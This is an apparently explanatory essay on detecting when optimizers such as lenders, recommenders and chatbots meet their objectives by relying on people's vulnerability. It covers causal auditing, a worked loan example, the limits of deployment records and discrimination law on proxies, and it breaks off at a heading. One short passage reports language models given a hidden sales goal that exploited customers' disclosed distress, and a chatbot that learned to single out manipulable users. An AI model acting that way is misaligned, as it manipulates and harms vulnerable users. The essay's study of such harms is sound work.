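# Detecting when an optimizer achieves its objective through vulnerability

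## How an optimizer can come to rely on people's vulnerability

An optimizer is any system that chooses actions or people to raise a measured quantity, which is its objective. A shop's recommendation system may have purchases as its objective, a chatbot may have thumbs-up ratings, and an automated benefits office may have the number of decisions that nobody appeals. Such numbers can usually rise in more than one way. A lender, for example, can sell more loans by reaching people whom a loan would help, or by reaching people who are too frightened, confused or short of money to turn a bad loan down. Both kinds of sale count the same, so an optimizer that works from the count alone will favour whoever responds most, and it can end up relying on people's vulnerability even though nobody at the firm planned it.

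*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes how this might happen on a social media platform that maximizes engagement. Users with depression may spend more time on sad and hopeless posts, and the algorithm treats that as an interest like any other and shows them more. This is harmless for someone who likes taco recipes, but it may worsen a depressed user's illness while increasing engagement. The paper proposes this mechanism but did not measure any platform. It also cites a deliberate case, a leaked Facebook document from 2017 about identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". A deliberate scheme may be documented in this way, but an auditor looking for an accidental one has only the model and its results to work from.

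### Who counts as vulnerable

Strümke and colleagues call a person vulnerable if permanent or momentary psychological characteristics make it particularly hard for them to choose autonomously and act with full awareness of the consequences. They limit the definition to psychological characteristics because digital settings expose mental conditions more than physical ones. But debt or isolation can have much the same effect, so a slightly wider definition is more useful for auditing. Here, vulnerability means a lasting or temporary condition that makes it unusually hard for a person to protect their own interests in a given setting. The setting matters because weak impulse control is a danger in a game that sells extras during play but may make no difference when the same person compares electricity tariffs.

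The definition covers both traits, such as an anxiety disorder, and states, such as an hour of anxiety. The review *Money and mental health* notes that people with bipolar disorder buy more during manic and hypomanic episodes, so the same customer can be vulnerable at some times and not others. Advertisers have also taken an interest in states, including ones that don't define a group protected by any statute. Tseng's *Making Vulnerability* recounts that in 2013 the marketing firm PHD claimed that women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and advised advertisers to target these "prime vulnerability moments".

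Statutes mostly protect fixed groups. American law on children's data, for instance, covers those under thirteen. Tseng argues against treating vulnerability as a yes-or-no status and follows the philosopher Florencia Luna, who describes it as layers that people acquire and lose as their circumstances change. In *Vulnerable by Design*, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues go further and argue that the technology causes the vulnerability. Diet videos don't harm most viewers, but a recommender that shows many of them to someone with an eating disorder may do considerable harm. Current European and British definitions of vulnerability do not clearly cover that person.

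DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, describe a case in which protecting a group labelled vulnerable harmed people outside it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, out of concern for children. The company responded by switching off erotic conversation for everybody, and adults who had formed attachments to their chatbots were so distressed that Replika posted advice on suicide prevention. DiPaola and Calo conclude that everyone is vulnerable sometimes and that design can make people vulnerable. They also caution, as others in this literature tend not to, that whether digital influence techniques work is an empirical question and that technology firms have an incentive to exaggerate their power over customers.

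The wider view seems right about where the danger lies, but if "vulnerable" applies to everyone, it no longer distinguishes anyone. The definition therefore includes "unusually", which keeps a comparison in place. The wider view also makes the auditor's job harder, because an auditor can often find out whether a customer is a child, but no register lists the people who were panicking about rent on a particular night.

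### Systems that target, allocate and persuade

Optimizers can reach vulnerable people in different ways, depending on what they choose.

- **Targeting systems** choose who receives an offer or an advertisement, as Facebook's audience tools do for advertisers.
- **Allocation systems** decide who gets something costly or has to undergo a check; a German furniture retailer, for example, used an automated score to decide which customers could pay after delivery.
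- **Persuading systems** choose what to say. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal, and 12 of them used a customer's disclosed distress or money trouble to push it; in an earlier experiment a chatbot trained on user feedback learned to single out the 2% of users it could manipulate.

### The causal vocabulary

Suppose a lender can send a loan offer to 200 of its 1,000 customers and wants as many extra loans as possible. A causal graph of its situation has an arrow wherever one thing is assumed to cause another:

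```
             loan search
           /             \
        v                    v
      offer --> click --> purchase <-- vulnerability --> late-night activity
```

The **treatment effect** of the offer is the chance that a person takes the loan with the offer minus the chance without it. Nobody can observe this for a single customer, because each person has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and only one occurs (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*). Researchers therefore compare groups and report averages for the whole population or for a subgroup.

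Group comparisons mislead when there is a **confounder**, a common cause that makes two variables move together without one causing the other. In the graph, people who have recently searched for loans get more offers, and they would also have borrowed more without any offer. Bashir and colleagues give the example that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, because higher social and economic position brings both books and dental care. The number of shelves is also a **proxy**, a recorded feature that stands in for an unrecorded trait. Buying a shelf doesn't improve anyone's gums, but counting shelves can help an insurer predict dental bills. An optimizer that selects people can likewise use any feature that goes along with a strong response, whether or not that feature causes anything.

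A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Here the click is a mediator, because the offer leads to a click and the click leads to a purchase. A **moderator** makes an effect larger or smaller without being changed by the cause. Vulnerability is a moderator if the offer works better on vulnerable people and has no influence on who is vulnerable. *Four Types of Effect Modification* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2007) includes that second condition in its definition. If a countdown clock on the offer frightens people into signing, the fright is a mediator because it lies on the path from offer to purchase. The dispute over whether platforms create vulnerability is therefore about whether vulnerability is a moderator or a mediator.

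VanderWeele and Robins also describe effect modification by proxy, in which a proxy stands in for a moderator. They imagine a randomized trial of a blood-pressure drug whose effect depends on a gene that also determines hair colour. The drug will probably seem to work better for one hair colour than for another, although hair colour has no influence on blood pressure. In the lender's graph, late-night activity has the role of hair colour, because vulnerability leads to it and no arrow runs from it to the purchase.

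Finally, a causal quantity is **identified** if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. If the lender sends trial offers at random, its records identify the offer's effect on customers who are active late at night, but not its effect on vulnerable customers, because no column shows which customers are vulnerable and adding more rows would not supply that information.

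### The lender's 200 offers

In this invented example, 200 of the lender's 1,000 customers are vulnerable. Without an offer, 5% of each group take a loan. With an offer, 30% of the vulnerable customers and 6% of the others do, so the offer raises uptake by 25 percentage points in the first group and 1 point in the second. The lender's records contain a flag for late-night activity, which marks 80% of the vulnerable customers and 5% of the others. The flag therefore marks 160 vulnerable customers and 40 others, for a total of 200, which is exactly the number of offers the lender has.

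Offers to the 200 flagged customers produce 160 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.01 = 40.4 extra purchases. A random 200 would, on average, contain 40 vulnerable people and 160 others and produce 40 × 0.25 + 160 × 0.01 = 11.6 extra purchases. The difference of 28.8 is the **targeting gain**, the improvement in the objective from using the optimizer's selection instead of choosing the same number of people at random.

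| Who gets the 200 offers | Vulnerable | Others | Extra purchases | Targeting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 200 | 40 | 160 | 11.6 | 0 |
| The 200 flagged customers | 160 | 40 | 40.4 | 28.8 |
| The 200 vulnerable customers, if a field named them | 200 | 0 | 50.0 | 38.4 |

The optimizer can find the rule in the second row with a simple comparison. If the lender first runs a randomized trial of the offers on other customers with the same mix of people, 25.2% of flagged customers with an offer take the loan, against 5% of those without. Among unflagged customers, the rates are 7.2% and 5%. The formula of VanderWeele and Robins gives the same differences by weighting the effect in each group by that group's share among the people with a given flag: 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.2 points for the flagged, and 0.05 × 25 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.2 points for everyone else. A program finds the rule by picking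 the larger number. Nothing in the program represents vulnerability, and the analyst who wrote it may sincerely believe that people who stay up late like loans.

The figures show that the lender's extra sales come almost entirely from people who find it unusually hard to look after their own interests. This is not enough to conclude that the loan is bad for the people who take it, since some of the 160 may badly need the money.

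Some evidence suggests that such a flag is realistic. Strümke and colleagues list irregular daily rhythms among the behavioural signs of depression. The review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* lists late-night play among the warning signs in gambling research, although one study it covers found most such signs too rare to predict harm on a given day. The closest commercial parallel is the German furniture retailer. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied about 250,000 of its orders and found that customers who ordered between midnight and six in the morning failed to pay 1.97% of the time, against 0.94% overall. They treat the hour of purchase as a sign of character, such as self-control, but this is an assumption, because their data cannot separate character from income. Defaulting is also not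 the same as being vulnerable. But the retailer did not need to know what late ordering indicated before using the hour, along with other digital traces, to decide who could pay by invoice.

A flag as accurate as the invented one would be unusual, but a much less accurate one would still increase sales. Suppose it marked 40% of the vulnerable customers (80 people) and 15% of the others (120 people). Most of the flagged customers would not be vulnerable, and a clinician would reject such a test. The lender would still get 21.2 extra purchases, nearly twice the 11.6 from random offers.

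### Why leaving the trait out changes so little

Withholding sensitive information from a system, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", may not stop it from relying on vulnerability. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the standard objection that proxies such as a person's location can carry the same information. In the loan example, there is no vulnerability field to remove. If the lender had one but its optimizer already worked from the flag, deleting the field would not change the list. If the optimizer had been using the field itself, deleting it would move the optimizer to its next-best option, reducing extra purchases from 50 to 40.4 and preserving three quarters of its targeting gain.

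Facebook ran something close to this experiment at full scale. After a lawsuit over housing discrimination, it agreed in 2019 to change a tool that takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds others like them. For housing, job and credit advertisements, the tool could no longer use age, gender, postcode or several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave the old and new versions the same lists, drawn from public voter records, and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. Given a list of only women, the old version reached an audience that was 96.1% female, and the new version, without the gender field, reached one that was 91.2% female. Given a list of Facebook's own employees, the new version reached an audience that was 88% male, compared with 54% for a list of random users.

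These lists were deliberately skewed by gender, which leaves many traces in online behaviour. Vulnerability may leave fainter ones. But the mechanism does not depend on the trait. The tool's objective favoured reproducing whatever the people on the list had in common, just as the lender's objective favours tracking whatever correlates with a strong response.

A system can pick up hidden traits even when it has no objective that rewards them. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) withheld age and income from survey and census data, then used several methods to arrange people by the similarity of their remaining answers. With their own method, position along one axis had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld trait, where 1 would be a perfect match. Standard methods reached 0.44 at most, so the remaining answers seem to hold more information about these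 traits than an ordinary system would pick up.

A model cannot infer vulnerability from a lender's records if nothing in them bears on it. Strümke and colleagues point to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing cannot add information the input lacked. The theorem rules out this inference only if the records as a whole contain no information about vulnerability. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that features that are useless as proxies individually can form a good one in combination. A lender that wanted to keep its optimizer from inferring vulnerability would have to remove every such combination, and to check that it had succeeded, it would need to know which of its customers are vulnerable.

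## What an auditor needs to measure, and why deployment records cannot supply it

Anyone who accuses the lender of exploiting vulnerable customers makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The selection claim is that the system picks vulnerable people more often than others. The reliance claim is that the system meets its objective because those people are vulnerable. The harm claim is that they end up worse off than they would have been without the offer. The loan example leaves the harm claim open, but the selection and reliance claims hold by construction, because the flag picks out most of the vulnerable customers and they make nearly all the extra purchases.

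### Selection, reliance and harm can occur separately

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit deliberately selects vulnerable people. It uses a predictive model to find residents at high risk of losing their homes and offers them services before that happens. According to California Policy Lab's *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, people who enrolled used street outreach or interim housing 71% less over 18 months than similar people who did not. However, the 335 people who enrolled may have been more determined or easier to reach than the 1,285 people on the outreach list they were compared with. A randomized trial that ends in 2027 should show how much of the difference the unit caused. Even if the true effect is much smaller, the unit's heavy selection of vulnerable people is not evidence of harm.

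An Indian programme is closer to the lender's case because its software selects people by how they respond. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, which decides which users of a free health-message service for mothers get a call from a health worker. Each week it ranks them by how much it predicts a call would improve their long-term listening, using data that include income and education. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, these calls reduced the loss of listeners by 32% compared with no calls. Calls made in simple rotation reduced it by 5%, which could be chance. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports on a later randomized trial with over 34,000 women, in which the calls led to significantly higher iron and calcium intake after birth. SAHELI seems to have done these women good, though much the same procedure would look sinister if a lender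 used income and education to find the people most responsive to a phone call. The trials don't show whether SAHELI favours the worst off, since nearly all the users are poor (about 90% live below the international poverty line).

An optimizer can also harm vulnerable people without selecting whom to target. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the outcome a decision maker maximizes, such as an insurer's revenue, from the outcome used to judge fairness, such as customers' welfare. They point out that treating two groups alike does not give them equal results if the groups respond differently. If the lender sent offers to all 1,000 customers, 50 of its 58 extra loans would still go to vulnerable people, who would bear most of the damage if the loans were bad.

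Selection without reliance is possible when a system chooses people by risk, meaning the outcome they would have if nobody intervened. In the loan example, 5% of each group borrows without an offer, so the late-night flag would not help software that predicted only who would borrow anyway. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) compared risk with response in five randomized trials, ranging from job training to acupuncture. High-risk people benefited more on average in most of the trials, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. An auditor who finds that a system favours high-risk people therefore can't assume that they are the ones who raise its numbers.

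### A number for reliance

The targeting gain is a natural starting point. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, define the same quantity as an average per person and call it the population average prescriptive effect. They argue that rules should be compared only when they treat the same number of people, because a rule that treats 80% of a population can produce a better average outcome than one that treats 20% and still do worse than treating a random 80%. They also show that a randomized trial can estimate the gain without any model of how people respond, even if a complicated machine learning program selects whom to treat. The lender could therefore get its figure of 28.8 from its own trial.

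But the targeting gain includes every kind of successful selection. A lender that was good at finding people whose cars had just broken down would also have a targeting gain. To isolate the part that depends on vulnerability, the auditor needs to compare the system with the best rule that does not favour vulnerable people, instead of with random selection. The comparison may make an exception for an allowed factor, a feature that the audit's standard permits the system to act on even if it is related to vulnerability.

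Let G(r) be the number of extra purchases under a rule r, which is the sum over all customers of the chance that r selects the customer times the effect of an offer on that customer. The audit quantity is

```
Q = G(system's rule) − max G(r)
```

The maximum is over all rules r that make the same number of offers, use only the lender's records and vulnerability itself, and satisfy

```
P(selected | vulnerable, a) = P(selected | not vulnerable, a)
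```

for every value a of the allowed factors. In words, among people with the same allowed factors, the comparison rule must select vulnerable people and others at the same rate.

If there are no allowed factors, the comparison rule must reach 20% of each group, as a random draw does on average, so Q is 40.4 − 11.6 = 28.8. This equals the targeting gain only because nothing besides vulnerability makes responses differ in the example. If the records also held a feature that predicted response but was unrelated to vulnerability, the comparison rule could use it, and Q would be smaller than the targeting gain.

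Now suppose the lender also records which customers have low account balances, and that 120 of the vulnerable customers and 180 of the others do. If the standard allows this factor, the best comparison rule gives all 200 offers to customers with low balances, without favouring the vulnerable ones among them. It reaches 80 vulnerable customers and 120 others.

| Allowed factor | Vulnerable customers the comparison rule reaches | Its extra purchases | Audit quantity |
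|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 11.6 | 28.8 |
| Low account balance | 80 | 21.2 | 19.2 |
| Late-night flag | 160 | 40.4 | 0 |

If the standard allows rules that use the flag itself, the lender's rule is already the best permitted one, so Q falls to zero even though the same people get offers.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) makes the same kind of comparison with data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its baseline rule detains 30% of defendants before trial and minimizes violent crime by those released. Requiring equal detention rates for black and white defendants raised that crime by an estimated 9%, and requiring equal rates only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions raised it by 4%. The paper notes that the requirement has no effect if every variable counts as legitimate. *Optimal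 Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a similar subtraction for rules that must give similar people similar chances. In both works the difference is a cost of fairness, and here it is what the lender earns by selecting in a way that tracks vulnerability.

No data set can determine which factors to allow. A low balance may be a good reason to offer somebody credit, or it may be what makes them unable to refuse. The choice also affects whether Q is evidence of reliance. With no allowed factors, Q can be large because vulnerable people respond strongly for an innocent reason, such as a greater need for credit. Allowing need as a factor removes this problem but requires a measurement of need.

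The comparison rule is also poorly suited to actual use. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under equal detention rates generally needs a different risk threshold for each group, and a lender could not apply separate thresholds to vulnerable customers without knowing who they are. Q also measures only exploitation that works by choosing who gets an offer, so it is zero for a lender that sends everyone the same manipulative offer.

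### Where vulnerability enters the causal graph

The method an auditor needs depends on the causal role that vulnerability plays.

Vulnerability is a starting cause if it shapes the records the system uses to make decisions. In the lender's graph, vulnerability leads to late-night activity, which has led to an offer since the optimizer began to select on the flag. The auditor then wants to know how much of vulnerability's influence on the offer travels along routes that the standard forbids. Path-specific effects separate the influence by route. Bian and colleagues cite work by Nabi and others (2019) that limits the influence along forbidden routes when training the decision rule.

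Strümke and colleagues describe a depressed user whose feed worsens the illness and thereby raises engagement. Vulnerability is a mediator in this case. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the feed's effect on engagement passes through the worsened state, a quantity called the natural indirect effect. An auditor who measures distress only after the feed has acted will count people whom the feed distressed as having been vulnerable beforehand.

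Vulnerability is a moderator if it changes the size of the response. The auditor should compare the offer's effect on vulnerable people with its effect on others, preferably in a randomized trial, and use the difference to calculate Q. A difference in response does not always make targeting profitable. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) gives the example of two text messages whose effects vary with income, although one works better at every income level. Personalizing by income then gains the sender nothing over sending everyone the better message. In two real experiments with flu vaccination messages, personalizing beat the best single message by 18% and 4%.

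The lender is in a different position because it has only 200 offers. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) credits Bhattacharya and Dupas (2012) with showing that the best rule under a budget selects the people with the largest treatment effects. Any recorded sign of a stronger response therefore helps the lender choose who gets an offer, even if the offer works on everyone.

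In the loan example, vulnerability is both a starting cause and a moderator. Because it is linked to the flag, the list contains 120 more vulnerable customers than a random draw would. Vulnerability also affects the response, which is 24 percentage points higher for each of these customers than for the customer they displace. With no allowed factors, the audit quantity Q is therefore 120 × 0.24 = 28.8. If either number were zero, Q would be zero.

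### Two lenders with identical records

All these calculations use the vulnerability column, which the lender does not have. The example of a second lender shows why data on flags, offers and purchases can't replace that column.

The second lender also has 1,000 customers, and 200 of them have a real need for credit. Many of these people work night shifts and must repair their car to keep their job, and this loan is the cheapest they can get. The percentages are the same as for the first lender, but they apply to need instead of vulnerability. For instance, the flag marks 80% of the people in need, and 30% of them borrow once they learn from an offer that the loan exists. This lender also has 200 vulnerable customers, but their vulnerability is unrelated to need, the flag or the response.

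Both lenders send their offers to the 200 flagged customers. Each can expect 50.4 purchases from those customers and 40 from the 800 who get no offer. The match goes beyond these totals. Let u stand for the hidden trait, which is vulnerability at the first lender and need at the second. The probability that a customer's record shows a flag value f, an offer value s and a purchase value y is

```
P(f, s, y) = Σ P(u) × P(f | u) × P(s | f) × P(y | s, u)
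```

where the sum runs over people with and without the trait. Every factor on the right has the same value at both lenders, so every possible record is equally likely at both. Collecting more records would only pin down the same probabilities more precisely. An audit that works from the records alone must therefore treat the two lenders alike, however clever its statistics. Yet with no allowed factors, Q is 28.8 at the first lender and zero at the second, where the flag rule is already independent of vulnerability.

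Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, calculate a minimum error rate for such an audit. Suppose it condemns a lender with probability p, clears it with probability q and declines to decide with probability r. These probabilities are the same for both lenders. Clearing the first lender is an error, and so is condemning the second, so the two error rates are q and p. They add up to 1 − r, so at least one is (1 − r)/2 or more. An audit that declines to decide 20% of the time will be wrong about one of the lenders at least 40% of the time, and one that always gives a verdict, at least half the time. Behera and Payal also built 272 simulated pairs of safe and harmful systems with identical records, and each of the nine audit rules they tried made the same decisions about both members of every pair. They do not estimate how common such pairs are in practice.

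Adding columns to the deployment records may not help. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes two scenarios in which group, score and outcome have the same joint distribution. The best predictor uses a stand-in for membership of a protected group in one scenario and something like wealth in the other. Even an auditor who sees the underlying features cannot tell the scenarios apart without assumptions about what the features mean or what causes what.

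There is a more general reason why purchases cannot show whether a customer is needy or vulnerable. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the joint product of what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. If both are reversed, the behaviour stays the same. A borrower who wants the loan and chooses well acts just like one who wants to avoid it and reliably chooses badly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the reversed one is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring wants from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", which no amount of observation can supply. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they probably share many of these assumptions, but an auditor still has to state them.

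### Evidence that could tell the lenders apart

The most direct approach is to measure vulnerability in a sample of customers. At the first lender, about 80 of every 100 flagged customers would turn out to be vulnerable, compared with about 20 at the second. An accurate measure would settle the selection claim, but Strümke and colleagues point out that vulnerability has no single marker and that an auditor has to test for specific conditions in specific settings. Diagnosis also relies heavily on self-reports, and some conditions impair the memory and concentration needed to report accurately. With a noisy measure, the auditor may get only bounds, a range of values consistent with the evidence.

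The sample may also need to be large. Behera and Payal tested a monitor that collects new outcomes labelled by group. In the main test, it separated the safe systems from the harmful ones in all 272 pairs, using 20,000 observations for each system. When they varied how rare the affected group was, how large the difference was and what share of outcomes was missing, only 4 of the 18 combinations gave a reliable verdict within 20,000 observations. Even a perfect measure of vulnerability would not settle the reliance claim if the vulnerable customers are also the ones who need credit.

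Later regret and default are relevant to the harm claim, but neither shows what would have happened without the offer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, and measures welfare by the reflective self's view. In this model, a rise in engagement can make the user better or worse off, and it is hard to tell which, even with detailed behavioural data and experiments on engagement. In the paper's example, a guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want a refill or may want the host to take the bowl away. Asking borrowers about the loan a few months later comes closer to the reflective view. But a night-shift worker may default because the car broke down again, and a vulnerable borrower who regrets the loan may have avoided eviction because of it.

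A randomized trial can show an auditor whether the offers leave flagged customers better or worse off on average, by whatever measure the trial records. The lender would withhold offers from a random half of these customers and follow both halves for a year. A trial that records only purchases would not distinguish the two lenders, because both would find the same 20.2-point effect among flagged customers. Randomizing how the offer works may be more useful. For instance, the lender could make a random half of the recipients wait two days before signing. If most of the extra purchases disappeared, pressure would be a likelier explanation than need, although someone with an urgent repair may also be unable to wait two days.

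Access to the model helps less in this example than it can with other systems, because both lenders run the same program and it contains nothing about why flagged customers respond. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants, so gives them all their average risk score of 20%, below the 30% threshold for detention. The official correctly sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and detains the last group. The scores match actual reoffending rates, so scores and outcomes alone do not expose the scheme, but an auditor with the program and its inputs could see that it does not use the available information about white defendants. An auditor with access to the lender's model could also run it on the records of volunteers whose vulnerability a clinician has assessed. This would show whether the model selects vulnerable people more often,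 but not how they would respond to an offer or whether the loan would benefit them.

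## What the law asks about proxies and about exploiting vulnerability

Two kinds of law bear on a system like the lender's. Discrimination law forbids decisions based on certain traits, such as race, sex and disability, and courts have had to decide when using a proxy for a trait counts as using the trait itself. Various consumer, financial, data protection and AI laws forbid firms from exploiting a person's weakness. Discrimination law deals with proxies more fully, but it protects few vulnerable people as such. The laws against exploiting weakness cover more of these people but give much less guidance on software that finds them by proxy.

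### Intention and effect in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer's tests and diploma requirements could be unlawful whatever its motive. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If it does, the claimant can still win by proposing a less exclusionary alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

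Disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent, and the leading case on what intent means is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs, and about 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators must have known that the preference would keep women out of the best jobs. The Supreme Court still upheld it, because the Constitution forbids only a choice made "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" its harm to a group.

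The lender fits neither description well. Its managers wanted sales and had no view about vulnerable people, so they did not choose the flag because of its effect on those people. "In spite of" doesn't fit either, because the lender's extra sales come from the people the practice may harm, whereas the harm to women in *Feeney* was a side effect of helping veterans. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* calls the intent rules "essentially useless" for algorithms, since a statistical process has no intentions, though the people who build or deploy it may have some. Managers who learned from an audit that frightened customers were buying, and kept the flag for that reason, would probably meet the *Feeney* standard, but managers who never looked would not.

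### Proxies that work because of the trait

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. The definition does not require intent, and the firm may not know that this is happening.

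Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership presumably predicts claims because many members have these cancers in the family, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic grounds. African Americans also pay more, but Prince and Schwarcz regard that as a coincidence, because race is not what makes membership predict claims. They suggest a statistical way to distinguish proxy discrimination from such coincidences. If each applicant's genetic risk were added to the insurer's model, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, whereas if race were added instead, membership would predict them just as well as before.

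Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, draw this definition as causal graphs. The proxy must owe its predictive power to a path that starts at the protected trait:

```
Proxy discrimination (direct link from trait to outcome)
    support group <-- Huntington's mutation --> health outcomes

Proxy discrimination (indirect link)
    part-time work <-- sex --> careful driving --> insurance claims

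Not proxy discrimination
    religion <-- education --> vocabulary
                     |
                     v
               qualifications
```

An insurer without access to genetic tests could use membership in a patients' support group to identify people with the mutation that causes Huntington's disease. A car insurer that cannot measure how carefully people drive could use part-time work as a proxy for being a woman, since women make fewer claims. The hiring program in the third graph scores applicants on vocabulary. It may put religious applicants at a disadvantage if education both enlarges vocabulary and weakens faith, but vocabulary would predict qualifications equally well if education had no effect on faith.

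The lender's situation resembles the Huntington's graph, with late-night activity corresponding to the support group and vulnerability to the mutation. Once the lender knows who is vulnerable, the flag does not further help it predict how people will respond. At the other lender, whose flagged customers need credit, the flag remains useful even when vulnerability is known, because it predicts a stronger response among both vulnerable customers and others. The definition therefore distinguishes two lenders with identical deployment records, provided that the auditor has measured vulnerability. The definition is also close to the reliance claim. With no allowed factors, the audit quantity Q measures in purchases the usefulness that Prince and Schwarcz describe in words.

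The indirect link makes the definition harder to apply to vulnerability. Suppose that depression costs some customers their jobs and they need a loan to get by. An optimizer that finds them by their late-night activity is responding to need, but the need comes from the depression, so the causal graph has the same shape as the one about driving. Prince and Schwarcz limit their concern to traits whose predictive power a firm cannot capture more directly with non-suspect data. Under that limit, a lender that recorded need and used it would not be engaging in proxy discrimination, but one that did not record need would be, even though both might select much the same people. Whether to excuse selection by need is again a question about which factors are allowed, and the causal graph does not answer it.

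### Inseparable proxies in European and British law

European Union law makes a similar division between direct and indirect discrimination but draws the line in a different place. Direct discrimination requires no intent and generally cannot be justified. In *Test-Achats*, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps predict claims. A firm accused of indirect discrimination, by contrast, can defend itself by showing a proportionate reason for its rule. A claimant therefore benefits greatly if a court treats the use of a proxy as direct discrimination, which courts do when the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected trait. Pregnancy, as a proxy for sex, is the standard example. Weerts and colleagues call this use of a proxy inherent direct discrimination.

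British judges have used a strict test for the link between a proxy and a protected trait. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, who was 61, had to pay while his wife did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because only men could lose by the rule between those ages. Later courts have spoken of "exact correspondence", which means that everyone the rule disadvantages must have the trait, even if some people with the trait are not disadvantaged.

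In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, since everybody may have a belief. A ban on only conspicuous, large signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues point out that this goes beyond exact correspondence, because somebody might wear a large sign for political reasons. The court was more cautious in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a Danish credit company had asked a customer for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and its close partner states. It held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, since no country can be presumed to have only one ethnic group. A strong statistical association may thus not be enough. Weerts and colleagues note that all 23 people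 born in Laos in a well-known American census dataset fall into the same racial category, but doubt that a court would accept Laos as an inextricable proxy.

These cases are hard to reconcile, and the courts have not set a threshold. Weerts and colleagues find that judges often ask whether the person would have met the criterion but for the protected trait. A man of 61 would have had a pension but for his sex. From this and the rest of the case law they build a test with two steps, using terms from the computer scientist Michael Tschantz:

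- **Proxy capacity** is how well the trait can be recovered from a feature or set of features. For direct discrimination, the link must be inextricable, which probably means deterministic and not merely probable.
- **Proxy use** is how far the model's output depends on a feature that has this capacity. The feature must have had a significant influence on the worse treatment, though it need not be the main cause.

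Both steps are necessary because many kinds of data have the capacity to reveal a protected trait. A face photograph reveals skin colour, but a program that works from photographs may ignore it. The requirement of use also excludes background circumstances. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that she was dismissed because the relationship had broken down.

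Capacity can also arise from a combination of features. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that begins to admit girls. Once many women have graduated, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but only men may have both attended the school and be over a certain age. They expect courts to accept at least some of these complex proxies, though nobody knows how many features a court would be willing to combine. Their test is meant to identify the clearest cases, so a system it does not flag may still discriminate unlawfully.

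If vulnerability were a protected trait, the lender's flag would easily satisfy the requirement of use, because the flag alone decides who gets an offer. It would fail the exact correspondence test for capacity, because it also marks 40 people who are not vulnerable. However, if vulnerability causes the difference in late-night activity, only about 5% of the 200 vulnerable customers, or 10 people, would have been flagged without it. At least 150 of the 160 flagged vulnerable customers could then say that they would have received no offer "but for" their vulnerability. A judge who required a deterministic link would still not call this direct discrimination. Few behavioural signs of distress could meet that standard, though membership of a scheme through which gamblers ban themselves from betting might come close.

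A court would more likely treat the flag as indirect discrimination and hear the lender's reasons for using it. Discrimination law has an advantage over a purely statistical test here, because the lender would have to say what legitimate aim the flag serves. Saying that these customers buy more may not be much of an answer if the auditor can show why they do.

### Disparate impact since 2025

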